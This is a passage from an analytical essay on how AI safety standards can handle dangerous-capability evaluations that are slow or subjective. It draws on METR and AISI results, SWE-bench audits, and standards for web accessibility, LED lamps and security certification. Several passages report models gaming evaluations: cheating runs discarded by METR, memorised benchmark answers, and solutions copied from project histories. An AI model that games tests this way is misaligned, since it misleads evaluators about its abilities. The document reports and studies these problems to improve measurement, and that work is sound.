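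The rule also takes time to apply. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs, which in theory takes about a day. In practice, the process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because several people have to check runs that software or staff have flagged as possible cheating.

METR's results were so sensitive partly because it had few long tasks. When it discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several of those tasks. The January version of its test set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these long tasks and used estimates for the rest. The choice of tasks also matters. When METR introduced that version, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, mainly because the tasks had changed.

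Estimates for other strong models have been similarly vague. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours. The model could do some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to establish an upper limit. AISI had the same difficulty because Mythos Preview completed its six longest hacking tasks every time, even with the token limit.

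METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such a task is probably a good way to test whether a model can do research, but the result depends on the opinion of particular experts, and a standards committee would have to show that other experts would agree. Longer tasks may therefore ease the shortage of data but make an objective verdict harder.

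### A quick test can be wrong too

A short, automated test avoids many of these difficulties and can appear to meet the drafting rules. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and the fix passes or fails on the project's own tests, with no human judgement in the scoring.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. In one case, a correct solution failed unless it included a function named "get_annotation". Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

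Those 82 problems are about 16% of the set. If a standard had required a score of 90%, a model that solved every sound problem might still have failed. The error would be worse in a test for a dangerous capability, because rejecting correct solutions makes a model look less capable than it is, and the model would then wrongly pass the safety standard.

The audit also found that a model could wrongly pass by remembering the answer. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, so it must have seen them in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

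In July it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, while human engineers who reviewed the same suspicious cases identified 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were so incomplete that unfinished work could pass. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of that score, so the best model must have passed many broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

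Both tests were objective in the sense that two laboratories could run them on the same model and agree on the score, but that score would have been partly wrong. A committee therefore needs evidence that a test measures what the requirement is about, as well as evidence that it is verifiable and fast. Gathering evidence of what a test measures can take much longer than running it. OpenAI had three experts review each candidate problem when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and the audit of what they missed came a year and a half later.

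### Which claims can an assessor verify?

A slow evaluation can give a pass-or-fail verdict if the claim is about the evaluation's result. In the table below, "protocol P" is a written test method that specifies the network, the tools, the computing budget and what counts as a success.

| Claim | Can an assessor verify it? |
|---|---|
| The model is incapable of taking over a company's network | No, because it covers networks, tools and attempts that nobody has tested |
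| The model can reach the central server under protocol P | Yes, and one genuine success is enough |
| The model reaches the central server in fewer than k of n runs under protocol P | Yes, by carrying out the n runs and counting the successes |
| The model's success rate under protocol P is below 5% | Yes, at a stated level of confidence, if the runs are independent |

The third claim is the easiest to write into a standard because the drafters do the statistics when they choose k and n, so the assessor doesn't have to. Under every rule in the next table, a model with a true success rate of 5% has at most a 5% chance of passing, but the chance for a model with a true rate of 1% differs from rule to rule. The run times again assume 20-hour runs, ten at once.

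| Rule for passing | Run time | Chance that a model with a 1% success rate fails |
|---|---|---|
| No success in 59 runs | 5 days | 45% |
| Fewer than 2 successes in 93 runs | 8.3 days | 24% |
| Fewer than 3 successes in 124 runs | 10.8 days | 13% |

The shortest test is the least predictable for a developer whose model is well below the limit. Another six days of testing would improve the verdict by cutting the chance of an unlucky failure from 45% to 13%. If the committee thinks that even a 1% success rate is dangerous, it should lower the limit and accept a longer test instead of relying on unlucky failures to catch such models.

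The drafters also need a rule on repeating the test. Under the earlier rule of fewer than five successes in ten, a model with a true success rate of 45% passes about half the time. If its developer could repeat the whole test and report only the best result, the model would have an 88% chance of passing within three tries. The protocol should fix the number of runs in advance and require the developer to report every run, including those that crashed.

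## What have other fields done when the direct test was too slow or too subjective?

Other fields also have to test properties that, like dangerous capabilities, are hard to test. Accessibility testers often disagree about whether a web page passes, LED lamps last longer than a manufacturer can wait, and security evaluations of software have often taken so long that the vendor had a newer version for sale before they finished. Standards bodies in these fields still wrote requirements, and there is some evidence on how well those requirements worked.

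### Do accessibility testers agree with each other?

Software can measure contrast, but many criteria in WCAG, W3C's guidelines for web accessibility, need a person to check them. W3C gives the example of a picture with the text alternative "red, white, and blue bird". A program accepts this text because a description is present, but a person can see that the picture is the American Airlines logo, which is what a blind visitor needs to know.

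W3C therefore had to decide when human judgement was reliable enough. *Testability Costs Too Much*, a List Apart article critical of the rule, reproduces the definition from a February 2003 W3C document. The definition required a belief that at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators would agree on the conclusion, but it did not require an actual count.

In *Testability and validity of WCAG 2.0*, Brajnik, Yilmaz and Harper (2010) asked 22 experts and 27 non-experts to evaluate four relatively complex web pages. About half of the success criteria missed the 80% threshold for agreement between evaluators, although W3C had already admitted them to the standard. The experts missed 32% of the true problems and had a false-positive rate of 20%. The non-experts missed 49% and had a false-positive rate of 42%, and their agreement was 6% lower.

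A second study, *Is accessibility conformance an elusive property?* (Brajnik, Yilmaz and Harper, 2012), had 25 experienced evaluators assess four pages that differed in layout, complexity and support for accessibility. Agreement averaged 70–75% and almost never reached 80%, and the error rate was around 29%. Trained novices agreed with each other about as often as the experienced evaluators did, but their results were 6–13% less valid. High agreement can therefore coexist with poor accuracy, as it did in the flawed programming benchmarks.

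Both studies used only four pages, so the exact percentages may not hold for other websites. The general finding is better supported, because W3C also concluded from its own research that any two auditors differ significantly, however proficient they are.

The 2012 study by Brajnik and colleagues also found that the best option was to pool the reports of two experienced evaluators who had worked separately, but this captured at most 76% of the true problems. If each expert missed 32%, as in the earlier study, and their mistakes were independent, the pair would find 90%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments and the result depends on how one pools the reports. Still, it suggests that experts miss many of the same problems, as two AI teams running the same evaluation probably would.

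The evaluators in these experiments couldn't talk to each other. In a blog post about the 2012 study, Brajnik and colleagues wrote that the result was less serious than it might seem, and that a discussion after the evaluation might improve agreement. Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues (2016) later tested something similar with 20 novices, who worked alone and then in pairs. Agreement rose by 10%, and the share of true problems they found rose by 8%. Discussion seems to help, but two people who have talked no longer provide independent checks on each other.

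### What did the testability rule keep out of WCAG 2.1?

People with cognitive and learning disabilities lost the most from the rule, because they need pages they can understand and W3C found criteria for understandability hard to measure. One existing criterion refers to a "lower secondary education level", but no language has a clear, recent and consistent definition of that level for text on the web.

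A W3C task force proposed 70 new criteria for these users. By W3C's count, only four to six entered WCAG 2.1, depending on interpretation. One is at level AA, which many organisations aim for, and the rest are at AAA, which few attempt. W3C calls the testability requirement a "structural barrier" to including people whose needs are not strictly testable.

A presentation by IBM (2017) lists nine of the proposals that reached the first public draft: Support Personalization, Timeouts, Plain Language, Manageable Blocks, Extra Symbols, Familiar Design, Minimize User Errors, Undo and Provide Support. Only Timeouts kept its name in the final version. The idea behind Support Personalization survived in a narrower form, and the other seven do not appear in it.

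Testability does not account for all of these losses. WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, told W3C that many of the draft criteria were not testable, but it also found many of them very difficult to understand. Lisa Seeman, a task force member, argued in an email exchange with Campbell (2020) that testability explained only some of the rejections. She said the task force had made many proposals more testable than criteria already in WCAG, but these still met objections about the burden on authors, the lack of tools and whether the criteria applied widely enough. She added that three objectors could stop a proposal under the consensus process. Campbell disputed her account of one rejection but agreed that organisations could object on such grounds. He also thought that the remaining difficulty lay in test methods that take account of context, which plainer wording wouldn't solve.

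W3C moved much of the excluded material into *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities*, which is optional guidance. A website can ignore all of it and still claim full WCAG conformance at level AA, so a buyer who relies on that claim learns little about whether people with cognitive disabilities can use the site.

An AI standard could develop the same gap. A committee that admitted only quick tests with high agreement would accept question sets on virology and probably reject trials of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory. Each decision might be reasonable under the rules, but the standard would not cover the risk that prompted it.

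### WCAG 3 and documented claims about process

*Requirements for WCAG 3.0* (W3C, 2026) acknowledges that the needs of people with low vision or cognitive disabilities tend not to fit true-or-false criteria. To address this, the current drafts of WCAG 3.0, the next major version of W3C's accessibility guidelines, include "assertions", in which an organisation states publicly that it followed a particular procedure.

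The September 2026 draft from W3C (2026) includes an assertion about captions, in which an organisation states that it tested its captions with people who need them and made changes to fix or mitigate the problems found. The organisation must publish the date of the testing and say who is making the claim. W3C recommends but doesn't require keeping internal records of the number of participants, their disabilities, and the problems and solutions.

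In an explainer from March, W3C (2026) describes assertions as reflecting work that independent testers cannot verify. Testers can check whether an assertion contains the required information, but not the results of the process it describes. Vanderheiden (2025), a member of the working group, wrote in an email that the only valid test of an assertion is whether somebody has made it. He argued that if the outcome were testable, it should have been a requirement.

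W3C limits what a website can gain from assertions. According to W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction*, content must meet all the core requirements to conform, which puts it in the third of six reporting tiers. Assertions count only towards tiers four to six, so a website with unreadable text can't make up for it by asserting that its staff had training. W3C hasn't yet decided how many assertions each tier needs, and it expects to take a few more years to finish the standard.

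Members of the working group raised several objections in March, according to W3C's *AGWG Teleconference* (2026). One thought that keeping the records would be a heavy burden because staff change jobs often, and doubted that users would gain much. Another worried that organisations would keep renewing the date of an assertion whatever happened to the content. A third wanted evidence that training authors in clear language leads to clearer pages. This last objection seems the strongest, since an organisation could truthfully report its training and still publish text that readers can't understand.

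Assertions also raised legal worries. In the April minutes, also titled *AGWG Teleconference* (2026), the group's co-chair reported that a travel company would not publish assertions because it feared becoming a target. A lawyer with long experience of accessibility cases said she preferred requirements based on outcomes, although the idea of assertions in general didn't alarm her. One member said that an example about choosing a video player with certain features looked testable and should perhaps be an ordinary requirement.

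Supporters of assertions answer that the alternative is often nothing. A participant in the May minutes from W3C (2026) explained that WCAG 2 captures a website's state at one moment and gives no information about the processes behind it. A supporter in March said that an organisation with an assertion is at least claiming to do something. On cheating, the co-chair thought the contradiction would be obvious if an organisation claimed to follow a style guide but its pages failed the related requirements.

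That last reply works only where a testable requirement covers the same subject. It wouldn't help much with an AI developer that asserted it had carefully evaluated a model for biological risks, because there may be no quick test to expose a careless evaluation. A process requirement for AI therefore needs records that an assessor can inspect. In a modest example of this, an earlier W3C draft required organisations that asserted they provided sign language at live events to publish a recording of one such event, which any viewer who knows the language could judge.

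### LED lamps and the limits of extrapolation

A lamp that lasts 50,000 hours could run continuously for more than five and a half years. LEDs usually fade instead of suddenly going dark, so lighting engineers often define an LED's lifetime as the time it takes for light output to fall to 70% of its initial value, which they call L70.

The Illuminating Engineering Society, a North American professional body, divided the problem between two documents. Under the test method, LM-80 (2008), a laboratory runs a sample of LEDs at controlled temperatures and a controlled current for at least 6,000 hours, a little over eight months, and measures their light output at least every 1,000 hours. TM-21 (2011) is a method for extrapolating from those measurements. These figures come from the original editions, and later ones changed some details.

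Under TM-21, engineers average the readings and leave out those from before 1,000 hours, since new LEDs can behave unusually and may even get brighter. They then fit an exponential curve:

Φ(t) = B × e^(−αt)

Here Φ(t) is the share of the initial light that remains after t hours, α is the rate of decay, and B is a constant that sets the height of the curve. To find L70, set Φ(t) to 0.7 and solve for t:

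L70 = ln(B / 0.7) / α

Suppose a manufacturer tests 20 LEDs for 6,000 hours, and the best curve has B = 0.99 and α = 0.000005 per hour. The LEDs then emit about 96% of their original light at the end of the test. The formula gives ln(0.99 / 0.7) / 0.000005, or about 69,000 hours.

The manufacturer can't claim 69,000 hours, however. TM-21 limits the projection to six times the length of the test for a sample of at least 20 LEDs, which is 36,000 hours here. With 10 to 19 LEDs the factor is 5.5, and with fewer than 10 the method doesn't apply. The manufacturer can therefore report only that L70 is more than 36,000 hours. To claim 69,000, it would have to continue the test to about 11,600 hours, or 16 months, and get the same curve.

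The limit is necessary because a small measurement error can greatly change the predicted life. A curve drawn through just two readings, 98.5% at 1,000 hours and 96.1% at 6,000, gives an L70 of about 70,000 hours. If the second reading were one percentage point lower, at 95.1%, L70 would be about 50,000 hours.

TM-21 is also narrower than most buyers need, because it predicts only how the LEDs fade. A lamp also contains electronics, solder and plastic, and it may go dark when a capacitor fails. Extrapolation is a proxy test, a quick test whose result stands in for a slower one, and here it covers only one way for a lamp to reach the end of its life.

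The IEC took a more cautious approach in IEC 62612, its 2013 performance standard for household LED lamps. The manufacturer declares a rated life, and the laboratory measures light output after 25% of that life or 6,000 hours, whichever comes first. It checks whether the lamp has kept the declared share of its light, for example at least 90% for the best category. The standard does not cover whether to accept claims about the lamp's life beyond the test period. This fits the rule in the ISO/IEC Directives that claims about lifetime need a reasonably quick test. The IEC had a quick test for early fading but not for a life of 50,000 hours, so it set a requirement only for early fading.

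EU law attaches a short test to the lifetime claim itself. Under the 2019 ecodesign regulation for light sources, an authority switches ten lamps on for 150 minutes and off for 30, and repeats this 1,200 times. The test takes five months and includes 3,000 hours of light. At least nine lamps must survive, and the light that remains must be at least:

100% × e^(3,000 × ln(0.7) / L70)

L70 is the lifetime the manufacturer declares. A lamp declared to last 15,000 hours must keep 93.1% of its light, and one declared to last 25,000 hours must keep 95.8%. The regulation caps this threshold at 96%, presumably because smaller losses are hard to measure reliably. Any declared lifetime above about 26,200 hours reaches the cap, so a lamp declared to last 100,000 hours must meet the same threshold as one declared to last 27,000. The test can therefore catch bad lamps but can't show whether a very long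 claim is exaggerated.

### Does AI capability have an ageing law?

Extrapolation works for LEDs because the same physical processes continue at roughly the same rate while temperature and current stay constant. The TM-21 committee could also compare possible curves with long test records from manufacturers. If a new process started at 20,000 hours, for instance because a seal failed, an exponential curve based on the first 6,000 hours would not predict its effect. That is another reason TM-21 limits projections to six times the length of the test.

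A trained AI model doesn't wear out, but the tools, prompts and computing power that people use with it change. Nobody can hold these constant after release the way a laboratory can hold an LED's temperature constant.

The closest thing to an ageing law is probably the relation between computing budget and success. In AISI's network attack, each doubling of the token budget raised success by about the same amount. At five percentage points per doubling, evaluators who stopped at 100 million tokens could estimate the result at 600 million, about 2.6 doublings more, by adding 13 points. For ten billion tokens they would add 33 points, but would have much less reason to trust the estimate.

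Even the first estimate relies on the set-up staying the same. A new tool might let a model pass a step where it had always got stuck, and the success rate would jump. The gains must also eventually slow, because no success rate can exceed 100%. Evaluators have no equivalent of the long LED records to show how far they can safely extrapolate, so copying TM-21's factor of six would be arbitrary.

Trends across successive models may help to predict when a future model will be able to complete a certain attack, much as past progress in lighting helps to predict next year's lamps. But an assessor can't judge the product in front of them from either trend.

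### Why did Common Criteria evaluations become so slow?

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is a framework for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. North American and European governments developed it in the 1990s to replace their separate schemes. The participating countries agreed to recognise each other's certificates, up to a certain level, so that a vendor wouldn't need a new evaluation for every market.

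Traditionally, the vendor wrote a "security target", which described the product, the threats it should resist and its security functions. The vendor also chose one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). At higher levels, evaluators examine the design in more detail and test more thoroughly. From EAL4 up, they also look at source code.

Much of the delay came from documents. Vendors often had to write design descriptions for a product they had already built, and the laboratory would return them with questions. An evaluation at EAL4 could easily take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The certificate covered one version in one configuration, so an important update could make it outdated soon after it arrived. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reported that vendors' unfamiliarity with the process was causing delays. It also found that the American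 scheme lacked performance measures, so it was hard to show that evaluations made products more secure.

Buyers could also misunderstand the results. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, but the security profile behind it assumed well-managed users who weren't hostile. The level showed how thoroughly the evaluators had checked a product's security claims, but a buyer had to read the security target to find out what those claims were. Two firewalls could both have EAL4 certificates even though their vendors had made different claims.

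### Protection profiles and repeatable tests

The American scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), began to change in 2009 and no longer lets vendors choose their own claims and levels. Evaluators now use a protection profile, which sets out the security requirements for a type of product and the tests for each requirement. For example, if a product has to verify digital certificates, the evaluator presents an expired certificate and checks that the product rejects it. NIAP also limited evaluations to about six months.

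In 2014 the countries in the recognition arrangement made a similar change, agreeing to write collaborative protection profiles with vendors and laboratories. For products without such a profile, they would generally recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL2, down from EAL4. They wanted comparable, reproducible results at a reasonable cost.

This solved much of the testability problem. Two laboratories that present the same expired certificate to the same product should get the same result. A buyer can also compare two firewalls because both met the same list of requirements.

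Critics argue that the new method gave up depth. An evaluator working through a list of tests may not study the design closely enough to find a flaw that nobody anticipated. NIAP expects a security target to contain exactly the requirements in the profile, so a vendor with a much stronger product gets no credit for the difference. A new type of product may have to wait for somebody to write a profile. European authorities continued to use deeper evaluations for smart cards and similar devices, where a successful attack can affect millions of people and the attackers may have excellent equipment.

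Deeper evaluation didn't guarantee a good result either. In 2017 Matúš Nemec and colleagues showed that a widely used cryptographic library from the chip maker Infineon generated weak keys. Products containing the library had passed Common Criteria evaluations at EAL5 and above. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on some 750,000 identity cards. One case can't settle whether deeper evaluations find more flaws on average, and they probably do, but it weakens any argument that a long evaluation guarantees safety.

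For AI, the equivalent of a protection profile would be a fixed list of threats and tests for a class of models. Developers would know what to expect, and evaluators could repeat the tests quickly on each new model. A fixed list would be a more serious limitation for AI than for firewalls, though. A profile can list a firewall's functions because its designers chose them, but AI developers don't choose all of a model's abilities, and some of the most important discoveries may be about abilities that nobody put on the list.

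### Fixed-time evaluation under EN 17640

Another way to control the length of an evaluation is to fix the amount of work in advance. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, introduced a certification of this kind in 2008. A laboratory normally has 25 person-days to examine a product, plus ten if the product uses cryptography, and finishes in about two months. Germany, Spain and the Netherlands later developed similar schemes.

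CEN and CENELEC turned the idea into a European standard, EN 17640:2022, which provides building blocks for certification schemes. Scheme designers choose the evaluation tasks and set the time for each, based on the type of product and the level of assurance.

The evaluators first check that they have the product and all the necessary documents. They review the claimed security functions, install the product following the vendor's instructions, and test whether the functions work. They also search for known vulnerabilities that might affect it. More demanding evaluations add attempts to exploit such vulnerabilities, penetration testing (in which evaluators look for their own ways to break in) and analysis of the cryptography.

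The standard is meant to work for the three assurance levels in the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019:

| Level | Attacks or risks it addresses | Minimum evaluation under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks | Review of the technical documentation |
| Substantial | Known risks, and attackers with limited skills and resources | Check for publicly known vulnerabilities, and tests that the security functions work correctly |
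| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | The same checks, and penetration tests of resistance to skilled attackers |

At the basic level, a scheme may allow the manufacturer to assess its own product. A committee applying the levels to AI would therefore have to decide what kind of attacker it was worried about before deciding how much work to require.

A failed evaluation is easy to interpret because the evaluators have found a function that doesn't work or a weakness they can exploit. A pass means only that competent people did the specified tasks for the specified time and found nothing serious enough to fail the product. They might have found something with another week.

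The value of a pass depends on how likely evaluators are to find a flaw in the time allowed. Suppose 40% of the products that arrive at a laboratory have a serious flaw, and evaluators find it 70% of the time. Out of 100 products, 60 pass because they have no serious flaw and 12 pass because the evaluators missed it. A buyer of a certified product then has a 17% chance of getting a flawed one (12 out of 72), compared with 40% without the evaluation. If evaluators found only 35% of the flaws, 26 flawed products would pass and the buyer's risk would be 30%, but the certificate would look the same.

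Fixed effort also tests some products more thoroughly than others. Twenty-five days may be plenty for a simple device, but evaluators could spend all of them on one part of an operating system. Scheme designers can allow more time for complex products or limit the scope of the evaluation. They also have to check the laboratories' competence, since 25 days of work meets the requirement whether a beginner or an expert does it.

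This method suits dangerous capability evaluations because elicitation has no natural end point. An assessor can verify that a team spent the required time, completed the tasks and reported what it found, even if nobody can verify that the model lacks the ability. The result is also available on a known date, which matters to a developer planning a release.

The EU's Code of Practice already gives an example evaluation period of 20 business days for AI models, but this specifies calendar time rather than the amount of work. One person could do 20 person-days in that period, and a team of five could do 100. AI evaluators also need a fixed computing budget.

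## How can an AI safety standard cover capabilities that take long to evaluate?

A committee has at least five ways to cover a capability that takes long to evaluate. It can use a quick test to decide which models need the slow one, or require developers to evaluate the capability rigorously and keep records. It can set a minimum amount of effort, or refer to a test method that another group maintains. It can also publish the whole standard provisionally until the methods mature. A good standard will probably combine several approaches, because each leaves gaps that another can partly fill.

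### Screening with a quick test

The committee could write: "If the model scores 50% or more on question set Q, the developer shall carry out the practice network evaluation before release." Question set Q is a proxy test that takes an afternoon, while the network evaluation takes weeks. The committee sets the threshold below the score at which it expects danger, to leave a safety margin.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) makes a similar proposal for deciding which general-purpose models the EU should classify as having systemic risk. It is an external study for the JRC and doesn't represent the JRC's position. Its "dual trigger" would consider both a model's general capabilities and its harmful tendencies on safety benchmarks, because a very capable model isn't necessarily dangerous and a weaker one may still be good at something harmful.

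Thorough safety testing is expensive, so Vanschoren divides it into two tiers. The first tier covers every model with a low-cost set of general benchmarks and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. The second adds targeted tests for risks such as cyberattacks, and applies to models above a capability threshold and models for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis. Other models are generally exempt from the second tier unless the quick tests find warning signs.

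The two parts of the proposal can conflict. The dual trigger should catch a mid-ranking model that is unusually good at hacking, but the tiers could exempt it before anybody tests its hacking. A committee could fix this by adding a short hacking test to the first tier.

Developers who follow the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* choose trigger points for quick, "lighter-touch" evaluations. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the tools a model has. For example, a developer might test a model each time its training compute doubles. Depending on the results, the developer investigates further or starts a full risk assessment. Even if the results are reassuring, the developer must still do the full assessment before release.

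The consequences of a false negative, in which the quick test clears a dangerous model, differ between the two approaches. Under the Code, the danger goes undiscovered until the assessment before release, although the developer's staff may use the model in the meantime. Under Vanschoren's tiers, developers might never run the slow test. A quick test that lets developers skip the slow one therefore needs much stronger evidence than a quick test that only makes the slow one happen earlier.

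To validate a proxy, the committee has to compare it with the slow evaluation on models that have had both. Suppose there are 40 such models, all older ones, and ten of them reached the central server in the slow evaluation. If all ten scored at least 62% on the question set, a threshold of 50% flags them with at least 12 points to spare. But by the same calculation as for runs of failed attempts, flagging ten out of ten is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a proxy that misses up to 26% of dangerous models. To bring this below 5%, the committee would need 59 dangerous models without a miss, and there may not be that many. Models from the same developer also tend to resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

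FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 expert-written chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with a US government centre for AI standards. Scale tested about 30 leading models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Its research lead said the team wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model. But a committee could not say whether 67% is alarming until someone had compared DualChem scores with the results of trials like the eight-week biology study.

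The main worry about screening is that false negatives go unnoticed, because the models it misses never get the full evaluation that would reveal the error. Lowering the screening threshold reduces false negatives but costs more. Suppose lowering it from 60% to 50% sends 20 more models to full evaluation, at $500,000 each, and catches one more dangerous model. The extra evaluations cost $10 million, so they are worthwhile if catching that model prevents more than $10 million of harm on average.

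The committee can also require the slow evaluation for a random sample of the models that pass the screening. If the proxy often misses dangerous models, the sample should eventually reveal it. The results would also help developers follow the Code of Practice, which requires their safety margin to account for the past accuracy of similar assessments.

### Can researchers shorten the tests?

Screening would be cheaper, and perhaps the slow evaluation too, if evaluators could get the same answer from fewer questions. Much of the recent research uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applies a version in which the probability of a correct answer is

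P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. Researchers first estimate a, b and c from the answers of many models. For a new model, the software updates its estimate of θ after each answer, picks the next question that should be most informative, and stops once the estimate is precise enough.

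A question is most informative about a model's ability when the model has about an even chance of answering it correctly. If guessing is impossible, a question gives a² × P × (1 − P) units of information, where P is the probability of a correct answer and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. With a = 1.5, a question with a 50% chance of a correct answer gives 0.56 units, while one with a 95% chance gives only 0.11. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so a standard error of 0.2 takes 25 units. Evaluators could get these from 45 of the 50% questions or 234 of the 95% questions.

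*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* describes benchmarks that take days or weeks to complete, and reports reaching the target precision with up to 90% fewer questions. But the later *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) tested two ways of choosing informative questions and found that neither was reliably better than random choice at reproducing the full benchmark's results. The released data covered only 12 models, several of them from 2023, so this finding doesn't refute adaptive testing, but it suggests that some of the savings may come simply from asking fewer questions. A random sample of 1,000 questions from a set of 10,000 gives a score within about three percentage points of the full result 95% of the time.

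*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, points out that adaptive tests give different models different questions, which makes results harder to compare and reproduce. Adaptive tests also add calendar time, since the software has to wait for one answer before it chooses the next question. A fixed subset of questions would suit a standard better. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how to choose one from safety benchmarks by using some models to select the questions and others to check the selection.

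These methods usually need a bank of questions that many models have already answered. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that no such bank may exist for new benchmarks or for safety-critical tasks that need comprehensive coverage. Its own method does not need one, because it checks during a run whether the results so far are sufficient. Better estimates of uncertainty can also help evaluators avoid stopping too early or doing runs that add nothing. In AI 800-3, NIST analyses 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks and shows that another type of statistical model often measures the uncertainty of scores more precisely.

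The savings are much smaller for the slowest evaluations. Cutting a 300-question test by 90% might reduce its run time from 12 minutes to two, but a network attack is a single task of 32 steps that depend on each other, so evaluators can't skip the first 29. They could test some steps separately, but that wouldn't show whether the model can carry a plan through to the end.

Rare behaviour needs a different approach, because a model might give safe answers to every question in a small test and still reveal dangerous information somewhere in a billion requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query produces the harmful behaviour in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They found that the largest probability observed grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast risks across up to three orders of magnitude of query volume,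 such as from 1,000 test queries to a million.

Forecasting the results of later queries from tested ones could help a committee set a requirement on safeguards, where each query takes seconds. It would help less with long attacks, because a thousand attempts of 20 hours each, run ten at a time, would take 83 days before the forecasting could begin. The forecast also assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, which is no longer true if an attacker invents a new trick.

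### Requiring a rigorous evaluation

A process requirement might read, "The developer shall evaluate the model's ability to attack computer networks and shall record the method and results." An assessor can check compliance in a few days even if the evaluation took three months.

The difficulty is to exclude careless evaluations. Under the Code of Practice, developers have to evaluate models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

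| Part of rigour | Meaning | Ways to demonstrate it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as possible within the test setting | Large enough samples, repeated runs, and keeping test questions out of the training data |
| External validity | The result is a suitable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test | A record of how the test environment differs from the real world |
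| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | An independent team repeats the evaluation, or the developer gives the EU's AI Office the materials to do so |

The definition is useful for drafters, but it isn't a verifiable requirement yet. "As accurate as scientifically possible" gives an assessor no criterion, and two experts could disagree about whether a sample was large enough. This is acceptable in the Code because the AI Office interprets the Code in light of its purpose, but a standard has to be usable by assessors who didn't help write it.

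The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) contains some practices that are easier to check. The network, whose members include the EU, Japan, Kenya, the UK and the US, advises evaluators to improve their prompts and settings on one set of tasks and keep a separate set for the final result, because they may otherwise keep adjusting the set-up until it suits those particular tasks. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. An assessor can check from the records that the two sets didn't overlap. However, evaluators may have few long tasks to split. With 31 tasks of eight hours or more, as METR had in January, they would have only six to nine left for the final result.

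One objection to process requirements is that a developer can meet them with an unsafe model. For instance, it could test the model with outdated hacking tools, record this accurately, and still conform. The records at least make the weakness visible, which W3C's assertions often don't. Under the Code, developers give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. If a crashed program had spoiled 10% of the runs, five samples would have a 41% chance of including at least one spoiled run, and 30 samples would have a 96% chance.

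Besides visibility, a process requirement in a standard needs a decision rule for what the developer must do after a bad result. Otherwise, a developer could discover that its model can attack a power station, file the report and release the model. The Code has such a rule, since developers who sign it also commit to defining measurable risk tiers and to proceeding only if they find the risks acceptable.

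### Setting a minimum effort

A requirement for a minimum effort applies fixed-time evaluation to AI. The committee could require 60 person-days of elicitation, for example, with a minimum number of attempts and a computing budget for each. The Code of Practice comes closest to this with its example of 20 business days. Because time alone isn't enough, the Code also requires evaluation teams to have a sufficient computing budget for long runs and repeats, and engineers who can fix bugs that would lower the score. Indications that evaluators are qualified include a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field.

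Any number of person-days the committee chooses will be somewhat arbitrary. In principle, the committee could give several teams different amounts of time with the same older model and see when extra days stop raising the score, but AISI's results with larger computing budgets suggest that there may be no clear point where this happens. The number will also become outdated. If AI agents take over much of elicitation, 60 person-days may come to mean far more work than the committee intended, or a developer may argue that it can do the same work in six.

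Developers may also treat the minimum as a target, and unskilled evaluators can meet it as easily as skilled ones. To deal with a similar problem, a chemistry laboratory that measures lead in food also analyses a reference sample with a known lead content. If it gets the wrong figure, it doesn't trust its other results.

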